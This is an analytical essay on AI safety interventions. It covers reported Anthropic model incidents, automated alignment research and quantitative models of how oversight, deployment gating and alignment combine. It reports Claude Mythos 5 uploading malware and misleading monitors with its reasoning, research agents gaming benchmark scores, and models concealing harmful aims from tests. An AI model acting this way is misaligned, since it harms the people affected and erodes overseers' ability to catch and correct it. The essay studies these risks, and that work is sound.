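The increase in awareness looks too small to explain the fall in escapes. Under the assumption above, a rise in awareness from 35% to 43% would reduce the measured escape rate by only about 12%, but it fell by 85%. So some of the improvement is probably real. However, the awareness and escape figures come from different tests, and a model might recognise a weakened sandbox much more easily than an ordinary task.

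The assumption could be wrong, because awareness doesn't always improve behaviour. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may decide that harmful actions don't matter. cheema complains that Anthropic publishes almost nothing about whether awareness makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

### Automated researchers and ten known failures

Chen and colleagues tested whether AI systems could do some of the work of aligning other AI systems. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to fix:

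- **Honesty:** deception, hallucination, concealing uncertainty, and sycophancy (giving up a correct answer to agree with the user)
- **Misuse and manipulation:** jailbreaks, and obeying instructions hidden in the data a model processes
- **Goals:** power seeking, and reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants)
- **Treatment of people:** social bias and privacy violations.

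The grouping is only for convenience. The agents worked on one failure at a time in teams of five, and tried to improve a model's scores on three to five public benchmarks. The measure of success on each benchmark was the fraction of the safety gap that a method closed:

> (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that goes from 60% to 90% has closed 75% of its gap to 100%. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. They also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

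The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. On deception, the agents closed 85% on average, compared with 20% for proposals from six experienced human researchers. That comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing their scores, while the humans submitted one idea each. More convincingly, the agents' methods also worked on an unseen benchmark and in longer simulated conversations.

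This is good evidence that training can reduce failures that researchers already know how to measure, but it is much weaker evidence of how far alignment can reduce the risk of catastrophe. Hallucination and social bias are serious faults, but they don't make a system seize power. A developer could close most of the gap on all ten failures and still have a model with a rare, dangerous aim that no benchmark covers.

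The study's evidence about more capable systems is also limited. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had trained, but even these larger models were small, with at most about seven billion parameters. The agents were also much more capable than the models they were fixing, whereas developers may in future need their best system to align a more capable successor.

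Chen and colleagues tried a small version of that. They had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Both scores come from the automated audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to do well on, so the comparison may favor Sonnet 5. Opus 4.8 is also only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, at 158 against 156 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which makes this a limited test of the idea.

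Nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks, which could bring the old behaviour back. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but cheating for a better score could do more damage where no benchmark can check the result.

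*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is about those harder cases. If each generation of AI helps to align the next, Bowkis and colleagues worry most that the research will look convincing but contain a systematic error that neither people nor AI systems notice. The developer would then confidently release a misaligned system. This worries them more than an AI sabotaging the work, or researchers failing to find a method and knowing it. They think such an error could go unnoticed because much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to judge. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing failures with benchmarks, and they acknowledge that their results may not carry over to research without benchmarks.

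### When the tests give no warning

Anthropic at first blamed its models' break-ins mainly on operational failure, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September 2026 it said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. It now attributes the behaviour partly to misalignment, including a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let the task continue.

The clearest example is Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the middle of the incident and edited what it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real barely changed its behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence piece by piece without the earlier context, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

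Anthropic's checks before release had not detected misalignment this severe. The company had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it isn't clear what they would do on the real internet.

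A model's written excuse can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested its new offline monitors on the incidents, they missed Mythos 5's because its reasoning led them to judge that no real harm was happening. Anthropic's new live blocking monitors did catch the behaviour. One fault in a model can therefore weaken both its alignment and the oversight meant to catch alignment failures.

The models pursued only the task they had been given, and Anthropic found no attempts to hide evidence. In October it published milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), including some in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. This is recklessness, which is fairly different from the harmful goals in the five-pathway example, though recklessness in a much more capable system might be enough for a catastrophe.

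### What a "low" risk rating rests on

The incidents contributed to Anthropic raising its published rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low". In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to the uncertainty that followed the disclosures. It kept the "low" rating for Opus 5.5 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* supports its rating with eight claims. Some are about alignment, such as the claim that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. Another is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and others are that monitoring and similar measures would probably limit the harm from a misaligned model. The rating therefore reflects alignment, oversight and limited ability together. To measure alignment's effectiveness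 alone, we would need to know the risk without monitoring.

The claim about covert abilities will also get harder to defend as models improve. Anthropic acknowledged that these abilities had grown in Mythos 5.2, which weakened several of its supporting arguments, but judged that the conclusions still held. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi tentatively agrees with the rating but worries that describing each model only by how it differs from the last will let Anthropic dismiss one small change after another, long after the original argument has stopped being credible.

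A made-up example shows why covert ability matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a harmful goal, and that a model without one passes the alignment tests 95% of the time. If a model with a harmful goal is bad at hiding it and passes only 10% of the time, a pass reduces the chance of a harmful goal from 10% to about 1%. If the model can hide the goal well enough to pass 95% of the time too, the chance stays at 10% after a pass. A test result that is strong evidence for one model can therefore be worthless for its successor. Better tools for reading a model's internal states could help, because they don't depend on the model's behavior. Anthropic already uses such tools, but they gave only weak evidence in its analysis of the incidents.

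### Another developer's system

Aligning one AI system does not change the goals of any other, even within the same company. The early version of Opus 4.8 existed before most of its alignment training, and Anthropic also made a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training to test its capabilities. These versions stay inside the company, where the second pathway in the example begins. Alignment fully blocks that pathway only if the training works early enough to cover them.

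Alignment spreads between companies more easily than gating does, because copying a good training method can improve a company's product, while adopting a gate may mean giving up a product. Anthropic has released the code for its automated researchers so that others can use it on their own models, and the method that worked on Opus 4.8 needed only about 2,400 training examples. Customers also give companies a reason to fix faults like those that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, but much less reason to remove a harmful aim that never showed up in ordinary work.

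A careful developer may also have little time before others catch up. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to improve alignment. Chief executive Dario Amodei called this a substantial delay, because the leading US companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. If aligning more capable systems takes longer than the developer's lead, a competitor could build an equally capable system before anyone knows how to align it.

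If the developers responsible for 70% of the 65 affected futures use alignment methods, and the methods work 90% of the time, alignment averts about 41 of the 100 catastrophes (0.7 × 0.9 × 65). The 90% is harder to defend than the 70%, because the developers would have to estimate it from tests that their models may recognise.

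## What do several imperfect interventions achieve together?

An intervention's added share is the fraction of the original risk it prevents beyond what the interventions already in place prevent. In the five-pathway example, perfect alignment prevents 65 of the 100 catastrophes if it comes first. If perfect gating is already in place, alignment prevents only 15 more, the ones that begin inside the developer before release. If perfect oversight is in place instead, alignment adds nothing, because oversight already blocks both pathways that alignment blocks.

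Gating averts 95 catastrophes when combined with either oversight or alignment. Oversight with alignment averts 85, the same as oversight alone. All three together avert 95, everything except the thefts. For anyone who already has oversight, spending money on alignment would be a waste only if the oversight never failed.

### Interventions that work some of the time

Suppose oversight works 50% of the time when it is needed, gating 60% and alignment 80%. These figures are made up, like the pathways, and don't come from the estimates in earlier sections. Suppose also that the interventions fail independently, so one failing doesn't change the chance that the others fail.

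| In place | Averted if perfect | Averted at 50%, 60% and 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | 85 | 42.5 |
| Gating | 80 | 48 |
| Alignment | 65 | 52 |
| Oversight and gating | 95 | 69.5 |
| Gating and alignment | 95 | 76 |
| Oversight and alignment | 85 | 68.5 |
| All three | 95 | 83.5 |

Alignment has the smallest solo share but now averts the most risk by itself, because 80% of 65 is more than 50% of 85. It is also no longer redundant, since it adds 26 points to oversight that works half the time and 14 points to oversight and gating together.

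To get the total for all three, we go through the pathways and multiply the failure rates of the interventions that cover each one.

| Pathway | Futures | Chance that every intervention covering it fails | Catastrophes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Released system with harmful goals | 50 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 4% | 2 |
| 2. System with harmful goals inside its developer | 15 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% | 1.5 |
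| 3. Misuse of a released system | 20 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% | 4 |
| 4. Stolen system | 5 | 100% | 5 |
| 5. Gradual loss of control | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| Total | 100 | | 16.5 |

The pathway that caused half of the catastrophes now causes about an eighth of the remaining ones, because three interventions cover it. Theft has gone from the smallest pathway to the largest. Perfect security against theft would have had a solo share of only 5% at the start, but it would now avert 30% of the remaining risk. So a small solo share is a poor reason to ignore an intervention that covers a pathway the others miss.

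### Which failure rate to halve

The multiplication in each row has the same form as a formula that Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg use in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). They consider threats of every kind, including asteroids and pandemics, and describe three layers of defence. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. The probability that a given threat causes extinction is

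> p = c · g · e

where c is the probability that the threat gets past prevention, g is the probability that it then gets past response, and e is the probability that it then gets past resilience.

A tiny value for any factor makes p tiny, so the worst threats are those with a real chance of getting past all three layers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this conclusion "somewhat obvious". Their more useful second conclusion is that people choosing where to spend money should compare relative rather than absolute reductions, because halving any one factor halves p, as with Carlsmith's six premises. That means asking how many times they could halve c, g or e with the money they have.

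In the first row of the table, 2 catastrophes remain on the pathway. Cutting oversight's failure rate by ten percentage points, from 50% to 40%, removes a fifth of them. The same cut removes a quarter if made to gating's failure rate (40% to 30%) and half if made to alignment's (20% to 10%).

A failure rate close to 100% is often hard to halve. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage is almost certain to be global, and there may be little anyone can do to lower that probability. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would therefore spend money on deflecting asteroids and securing food production for survivors.

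Their third conclusion is that a large enough budget should cover all three layers, because each layer gets more expensive to improve as it gets better. Suppose the first halving of any layer's failure rate costs 1 million dollars, the second costs 2 million and the third costs 4 million. Spending 7 million on one layer buys three halvings and cuts the risk to 1/8 of its original level. The same money spread across all three layers buys five halvings (three at 1 million and two at 2 million) and cuts the risk to 1/32. A budget of only 1 million buys one halving, so it is best spent on whichever layer is cheapest to halve.

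The formula covers one threat at a time, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not settle how to divide money between threats. When there are several pathways, an intervention that halves a failure rate halves the remaining risk only on the pathways it covers.

| Improvement, starting from all three interventions | Further catastrophes averted |
|---|---|
| Oversight fails 25% of the time instead of 50% | 3.75 |
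| Gating fails 20% of the time instead of 40% | 5 |
| Alignment fails 10% of the time instead of 20% | 1.75 |

Alignment has the lowest failure rate and averts the most risk by itself, but halving its failure rate again averts the least additional risk. It covers only pathways 1 and 2, where the other interventions have already left little risk to avert. Gating covers two of the three pathways with the most remaining risk. The example doesn't include costs, and halving a failure rate of 40% may cost much more than halving one of 20%.

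### If the interventions fail together

Engineers call stacking safeguards "defence in depth". According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), everyone recommends layers and "nobody says what a layer is worth". If the layers fail independently, multiplying their failure rates gives the chance that all of them fail, which shows how much each layer adds. If they don't, a layer may add much less.

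Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much correlated failures can matter. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time, independently, all ten would fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, that rate rises to 10%. Nine of them then add nothing, and a single technique with a 1% failure rate would be ten times safer than all ten combined.

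In the five-pathway example, the worst case is that the failures coincide as far as their rates allow. Whenever alignment fails, gating fails too, and whenever gating fails, so does oversight. Each pathway is then only as safe as the best intervention covering it. Pathway 1 goes through 20% of the time instead of 4%, and the catastrophes left on the five pathways are

> 10 + 3 + 8 + 5 + 4 = 30

So the three interventions avert 70 catastrophes, not 83.5. Gating and alignment would avert the same 70 without oversight, because every pathway that oversight covers is also covered by an intervention that fails less often. Oversight still works half the time, but never when the others have failed.

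If the failures instead overlapped as little as possible, at least one intervention would always work on pathways 1, 2 and 3, and the total would be 91. The same three effectiveness figures are therefore consistent with any total from 70 to 91.

Even moderate overlap between the interventions' failures noticeably reduces how many catastrophes are prevented. Suppose there is a 10% chance of some condition that defeats all three interventions at once, and that they otherwise fail independently, with the same overall failure rates as before. The total prevented then falls to about 78. Most of the loss is on pathway 1, where the catastrophes left rise from 2 to 5.7. This pathway is the most sensitive to a shared weakness because all three interventions cover it, and its low figure came from multiplying their failure rates.

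A model that recognises tests and conceals its aims could defeat several safeguards at once. It could look aligned to its developers, pass the checks before release, and write harmless-looking reasoning for the monitors to read. In a milder case, Claude Mythos 5's mistaken reasoning also misled Anthropic's offline monitors. Companies can also cause several safeguards to fail together. One that is behind its rivals and short of money might cut its alignment research, release tests and monitoring staff in the same month.

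### Do safety techniques share weaknesses?

Dung and Mai compared seven AI alignment techniques across seven failure modes. They define a failure mode as a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. One of the seven is that the technique is so expensive, or reduces the system's performance so much, that developers don't use it.

| Technique | How it works | Likely to cost too much? | How many of the other six failure modes it has |
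|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People judge a system's outputs and training rewards the ones they prefer | No | 5 |
| AI feedback | An AI system does the judging, following written principles | No | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A less capable supervisor trains a more capable system | No | 6 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | Unclear | 5 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change the internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | No | 2 |
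| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals | Yes | 0, with 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems, and training builds the combined skill into a stronger one | Yes | 1 |

The first three techniques fit easily into the way companies already train their models, and they share five failure modes:

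- Capabilities become extreme, or jump suddenly from one system to the next.
- Systems learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals.
- Training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a system misbehave in many other areas.
- Judging a piece of work turns out to be about as hard as doing it.
- Systems generalise from their alignment training in dangerous ways.

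The remaining failure mode is collusion between AI systems. Human feedback escapes it because no second AI system takes part in the training.

Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on the three cheap techniques is risky, since a single condition could make all three fail. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair because the table shows only one shared weakness, dangerous generalisation, although nobody has yet shown that debate works in a state-of-the-art model. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest weaknesses, but Dung and Mai expect companies to avoid them for fear of falling behind. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could adopt them.

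They also argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances from other techniques to a more reliable one that fails in the same circumstances. For example, if one technique fails 20% of the time, adding another that also fails 20% of the time, always in the same cases, leaves the failure rate at 20%. Adding one that fails 40% of the time, independently, reduces it to 8%.

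This is weak evidence of how correlated the failures are. Dung and Mai reached their judgments by argument, not experiment, and call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". Their discussion of iterated amplification includes two failure modes, deception and collusion, that their table leaves out. And even when two techniques are vulnerable to the same condition, one may work in a case where the other fails.

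The study also covers only methods for building safe systems, not monitoring, safety evaluations or governance, so it doesn't show whether oversight and gating fail when alignment does. It is more relevant to the 80% success rate we assumed for alignment. A developer could reach that figure by combining three techniques that each fail 58% of the time, because if their failures are independent, all three fail at once about 20% of the time. If they always fail together, alignment works only 42% of the time, and alone it would avert 27 of the 100 catastrophes instead of 52.

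Researchers have measured correlated failure in software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, who tested whether independently written versions of a program would protect against each other's bugs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same difficult places.

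AI models also make correlated errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also reports a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems in five programming languages. Taking a majority vote among five models' programs achieved less than half of the reliability gain that would have been possible if their errors were independent. Other work cited in the paper found that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as judge favours models similar to itself.

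These findings are about ordinary mistakes in code and judgement, so they may not fully apply to monitoring. An AI monitor doesn't have to write a correct program to notice that an agent is using stolen credentials. But the findings are evidence against assuming that one model watching another is always an independent safeguard, particularly if both come from the same company. A monitor from another company may help, though the programs in Nogueira's study came from different models and still failed together.

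### When one safeguard weakens another

So far, we have assumed that each intervention is equally effective whatever else is in place. That may be wrong even if the failures are independent. Suppose a developer is so pleased with its alignment training that it monitors less, and oversight's effectiveness drops from 50% to 30%. The three interventions then avert 80.5 catastrophes instead of 83.5. If the developer stops monitoring completely, they avert 76. In both cases, more than half of the extra catastrophes come from human misuse, which alignment training does not prevent.

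Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their formula leaves out interactions like this. In their example, travel restrictions during a pandemic could slow research on a treatment but might also make it harder for malicious groups to act. They also describe how damage in one place can disable a defence in another. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway at an airport crowded with planes diverted by a terrorist attack at another airport. The congestion kept the airport from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

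In the Crucial Scenario described earlier, for example, saving a small city in 2030 removes the pressure for a ban that might have saved humanity in 2040. Cappelen and colleagues call this a hidden opportunity cost of much safety research.

Preventing an accident can raise or lower the risk of a later catastrophe, depending on how well the safety technology works afterwards. Suppose that an accident would certainly happen without the technology, that it would have a 20% chance of leading to a lasting ban, and that the risk of a later catastrophe is 10% without a ban and zero with one. If the accident happens, the later risk is 8%. If the technology prevents the accident but is useless afterwards, the later risk is 10%. If it also removes 30% of the later risk, that risk is 7%, so the technology both prevents the accident and lowers the later risk.

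In general, the technology lowers the later risk if

> fraction of the later risk that it removes > probability of the accident × probability that the accident leads to a ban

If the accident had only a 10% chance of happening, a technology that removes more than 2% of the later risk would pass. In the Crucial Scenario, the left side is zero and the right side isn't. That can happen, but most safety work probably carries over to later systems at least a little, and the lives in the city also count.

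It is hard to estimate how likely an accident is to lead to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues think that small accidents are likely to happen but unlikely to cause a ban, and that large ones are unlikely to happen but likely to cause one. An AI system would also have to be clearly to blame, and the fault would have to look hard for developers to fix. In the break-in at Hugging Face, an AI system was clearly to blame, but the fault looked easy to fix, and the incident led to paused training, not a ban. Precedents from other industries are mixed. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but cars kill over a million people a year and governments haven't banned them.

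Their practical proposal is "accident leveraging", which means preparing to use an accident or near-accident to get dangerous research banned. They add that anyone who takes this seriously may have reason to prefer rules that hold companies liable after an accident over rules that require a licence before release, because licensing prevents more accidents. The Crucial Scenario therefore conflicts directly with deployment gating. This preference for liability is also the least convincing part of the argument, since it gives up a known protection for a political reaction that may never come.

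In a later reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne stressed that the proposal doesn't support causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. Near-accidents suit the proposal better than accidents, because a safeguard can stop the harm and still leave a record that alarms people. In the Crucial Scenario, someone could have published what the system in 2030 tried to do.

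Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, describes the reverse problem, in which an attempted ban weakens later oversight. After a warning, governments move towards a ban and funding for AI research dries up. A powerful system still appears, though more slowly and mostly by improving itself. Because people have stopped keeping up with the technology, their methods for controlling it are out of date. Grossi compares this to nuclear power, where cutting research after the well-known accidents arguably left the world with older, less safe reactors. A ban that allowed safety research could reduce the problem, though some of that research needs access to capable systems.

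### Estimating the chance that every layer fails

The chance that several safeguards all fail can be written without assuming independence. Each failure rate just has to be conditional on the earlier failures. Cappelen and colleagues use this approach to estimate the probability that AI destroys humanity, often called P(doom), from their four ways of surviving:

> P(doom) = P(no technical plateau)
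> × P(no ban, given no technical plateau)
> × P(alignment fails, given neither plateau nor ban)
> × P(oversight fails, given that all the others have failed)

They compare it to tossing up to four weighted coins, stopping at the first heads. Humanity survives if any coin lands heads. Here are their estimates for several imaginary people, where each chance of success assumes the layers to its left have failed.

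| Person | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's P(doom) is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates of each layer's chance of failure differ by only a factor of nine. Cappelen and colleagues also consider a hesitant pessimist who puts each layer's chance of success between 5% and 25%. They calculate a P(doom) of roughly 24% to 81% for this person, but the lower figure should be about 32%, since 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32.

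They conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%, because they think the difficulties facing each layer rule out the strong optimist's numbers. Suppose somebody thinks there is an 80% chance that a plateau or a ban will keep extremely powerful systems from existing. To keep P(doom) below 5%, that person must also believe that alignment or oversight has more than a 75% chance of working if such systems do appear. This calculation is a useful check on anyone who is confident that the risk is tiny, but it isn't evidence for any particular number, because every input is a judgement.

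The conditions are also easy to forget when choosing the inputs. Grossi points out that the best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use AI, which could depend on that AI being aligned. Suppose we have no idea whether oversight will work, so we give it 50%, and half of that comes from methods that need aligned AI. Once alignment has failed, those methods are gone, and oversight's chance is only 25%. The moderate optimist's P(doom) becomes

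> 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 ≈ 9.4%

This is 50% higher than 6.25% (Grossi writes "roughly a 33% increase", which is too low). If some oversight methods also depend on a successful ban, his estimate rises to 10.4%.

This objection doesn't undermine the formula, because Cappelen and colleagues already define the probability for oversight as conditional on alignment having failed. Someone who meant 50% under that condition doesn't need to change anything. Grossi's numbers also depend on how he divides up the methods, and he admits that giving unknown options equal odds is controversial. A less capable AI system might also be trustworthy enough to monitor a more capable one whose alignment had failed. But Grossi seems right about the direction of the error. People usually think about how well oversight works in general, while the formula requires an estimate of how well it works when alignment has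 already failed, and oversight is probably harder in those cases.

In his commentary *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025), Leonard Dung warns that the method may also overestimate the risk by overlooking some ways to survive. In particular, there might be many superhuman AI systems, and the aligned ones might restrain the others. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they are happy to add this as a fifth way to survive. They accept that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, but doubt that it is far too high, because they think their list covers most of the plausible ways.

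Grossi is less sure that anyone can know this. Adding one unknown way to survive, with a 50% chance of working, would halve the moderate optimist's P(doom) to about 3.1%. Adding four would lower it to 0.39%. He sees no sensible basis for choosing between these figures, so he thinks P(doom) can only be stated relative to an assumption about which ways to survive are missing from the list.

The estimate is an upper bound only if the four conditional probabilities are correct. If people have assigned oversight its success rate in ordinary conditions, the true risk could be higher than the estimate, even though the list omits several ways to survive.

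## How should safety interventions be compared, if not by share of risk?

In the five-pathway example, oversight, gating and alignment can each rank first, depending on what we measure. Every row of this table uses the same pathways, with the highest figure in bold.

| Measure | Oversight | Gating | Alignment | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo share | **85** | 80 | 65 | Ruling out work that could never matter much |
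| Effect alone, at 50%, 60% and 80% effectiveness | 42.5 | 48 | **52** | Choosing a single safeguard |
| Added share, with the other two in place | 7.5 | **15** | 14 | Choosing which safeguard to keep or drop |
| Average share over all orders, if all three are perfect | 34.2 | **36.7** | 24.2 | Dividing credit |
| Added share per unit of cost, at costs of 2, 5 and 7 | **3.75** | 3 | 2 | Getting the most from a small budget |

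The figures show how many of the original 100 catastrophes are averted, and the last row divides that number by cost. The costs, like the rest of the example, are invented.

The solo share assumes that an intervention always works and that nothing else is in place. The second row drops the first assumption. Epidemiologists make the same correction, because even a successful health programme usually removes only part of a risk factor. *Pathway-specific population attributable fractions* gives the example of a cigarette tax that cuts the number of cigarettes people smoke by 5%. The share of disease due to smoking is a poor guide to the tax's effect, so epidemiologists calculate an "impact fraction" for the tax itself.

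A health programme also can't undo past exposure, so someone who quits smoking after thirty years may still get ill from it. Similarly, a gate that every developer adopts tomorrow would not affect open-weight models that people have already downloaded. If one of those is dangerous enough, even perfect gates would avert less than their solo share.

Alignment ranks first in the second row because it is the most reliable of the three. This row would suit a developer that had no safeguards and could add only one. Developers are rarely in that position.

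### What an intervention adds to the others

The third row drops the other assumption, that nothing else is in place. Epidemiologists call the added share a sequential attributable fraction, a term that Eide and Gefeller introduced in 1995. Ferguson, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating average attributable fractions with confidence intervals for cohort and case-control studies*, write it for two risk factors as

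> λ₂|₁ = λ₁₂ − λ₁

where λ₁ is the fraction of disease that removing factor 1 would prevent, λ₁₂ is the fraction that removing both would prevent, and λ₂|₁ is what removing factor 2 adds. Oversight alone averts 42.5 catastrophes, and oversight with gating averts 69.5, so gating adds 27 to oversight. If alignment is there too, gating adds only 15.

That is still the most of the three, mainly because nothing else blocks gradual loss of control. Oversight adds the least, so a developer that has all three and must give one up would lose least by giving up oversight, even though it has the largest solo share.

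The subtraction is harder if one intervention changes how well another works. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020) explain this with diet and blood pressure in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*. After people's diets improve, treating high blood pressure prevents fewer strokes, because the better diet has already prevented some of them and has also lowered some people's blood pressure, so fewer people need the treatment. The usual calculations, including the team's own earlier software, account for the first effect but not the second.

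Suppose alignment training also makes a model's written reasoning more honest, which raises oversight's effectiveness from 50% to 60%. Alignment's added share then rises from 14 to 15.5, while gating's falls from 15 to 13.2 because better oversight catches some of what the gates would have stopped. Alignment now has the larger added share, although neither intervention's own effectiveness has changed.

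### Dividing the credit

The share each intervention adds depends on the order in which we add them. If alignment comes first, then gating, then oversight, they add 52, 24 and 7.5. If oversight comes first, then gating, then alignment, they add 42.5, 27 and 14. Both orders total 83.5, but the first intervention gets much of the credit.

One solution is to fix the order. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, split a total fraction among risk factors according to a set sequence. The obvious sequence for AI safety is alignment during training, then gating at release, then oversight during use. But a funder deciding what to pay for next needs to know which interventions are already in place, whichever stage they act at. For example, monitoring may have been running for years before anyone finds an alignment method that works.

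Eide and Gefeller's solution was to average over every possible order. Three interventions have six orders. If all three are perfect, oversight comes first in two of those orders and adds 85 each time. It comes second after gating once (adding 15) and second after alignment once (adding 20). In the remaining two orders it comes last and adds nothing. The average is

> (85 + 85 + 15 + 20 + 0 + 0) ÷ 6 ≈ 34.2

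The same calculation gives 36.7 for gating and 24.2 for alignment. The three averages add up to 95, the total the interventions avert together, whereas the shares each would avert alone add up to 230.

Game theorists call this average the Shapley value, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in the 1950s to divide a group's winnings among its members. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* defines it as a player's average marginal contribution over all orders, and notes that it is the only rule that satisfies a set of conditions, including that the shares add up to the total and that two players who always contribute the same amount get the same share.

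When every intervention is perfect and each catastrophe has a single pathway, a shortcut is to split each catastrophe equally among the interventions that would have prevented it. Each of the three gets a third of the 50 in the first pathway, oversight and alignment each get half of the 15 in the second, and so on. This gives the same 34.2, 36.7 and 24.2.

Chen and Lee (2018), in *Attributing diseases to multiple pathways*, use a similar equal split for legal liability. When an exposure causes a disease together with a second factor, they assign the exposure half of the responsibility if it didn't produce that factor and all of it if it did. To compare interventions, they work without this split. They give each pathway its own fraction of the disease, so that the fractions add up to 100%, and add up the fractions of the pathways that an intervention blocks. The five-pathway table uses this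 method to produce solo shares. The causal-pie weights mentioned earlier also add up to 100%, but they divide the disease among the separate and combined effects of the exposures.

Averaging over all the orders in which risk factors could be removed can be useful when many factors occur together and no order is natural. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell did this for ten risk factors for stroke, using data from 32 countries. Ten factors can be removed in more than 3.6 million orders, so they sampled 10,000. They estimated that removing all ten would prevent 88.6% of strokes, with high blood pressure accounting for 23.0 percentage points and physical inactivity for 19.5. Inactivity accounted for 16.5 points in a version of the model without its effects on other risk factors, such as blood pressure and waist size. The estimates depend on an assumed diagram of what causes what, which they describe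 as a rough approximation at best.

The averages in the table are also sensitive to how effective the interventions are and which ones are listed. The table assumes perfect interventions. At the previous section's effectiveness figures, the averages become 23 for oversight, 29.5 for gating and 31 for alignment, so alignment leads. If we add a perfectly enforced ban on building any system capable of catastrophe, which would block all five pathways, gating loses its lead and ties with oversight at 24.2, only because the ban would prevent the same catastrophes.

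These averages are a reasonable way to divide a prize or the cost of a joint project. They are a poor guide to what to do next, because they cover every order in which interventions could be added, whereas the next intervention will be added to the ones already in place.

### What engineers measure

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants have a similar problem. They want to know which of a plant's thousands of parts matter most to safety, when many of those parts back each other up. They start from a fault tree like Barrett and Baum's and work out its pathways, which they call minimal cut sets. These are the smallest sets of failures that together cause an accident.

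A part's Birnbaum importance, a measure the statistician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed in the late 1960s, is the risk if the part has certainly failed minus the risk if it certainly works. Its Fussell-Vesely importance is the probability that an accident involved at least one completed cut set containing the part. In practice, engineers often calculate this as the fraction by which the present risk would fall if the part never failed.

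Here are both measures for the five-pathway example, with all three interventions in place and 16.5 catastrophes still happening.

| | Oversight | Gating | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance (catastrophes out of 100) | 15 | 25 | 17.5 |
| Of these, already averted | 7.5 | 15 | 14 |
| Of these, still happening | 7.5 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Fussell-Vesely importance (share of the 16.5) | 45% | 61% | 21% |

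With oversight and gating at their usual effectiveness, 30.5 catastrophes happen if alignment always fails and 13 if it always works, a difference of 17.5. Alignment works 80% of the time, so it averts 14 of those 17.5 catastrophes, which is its added share, and the other 3.5 still happen.

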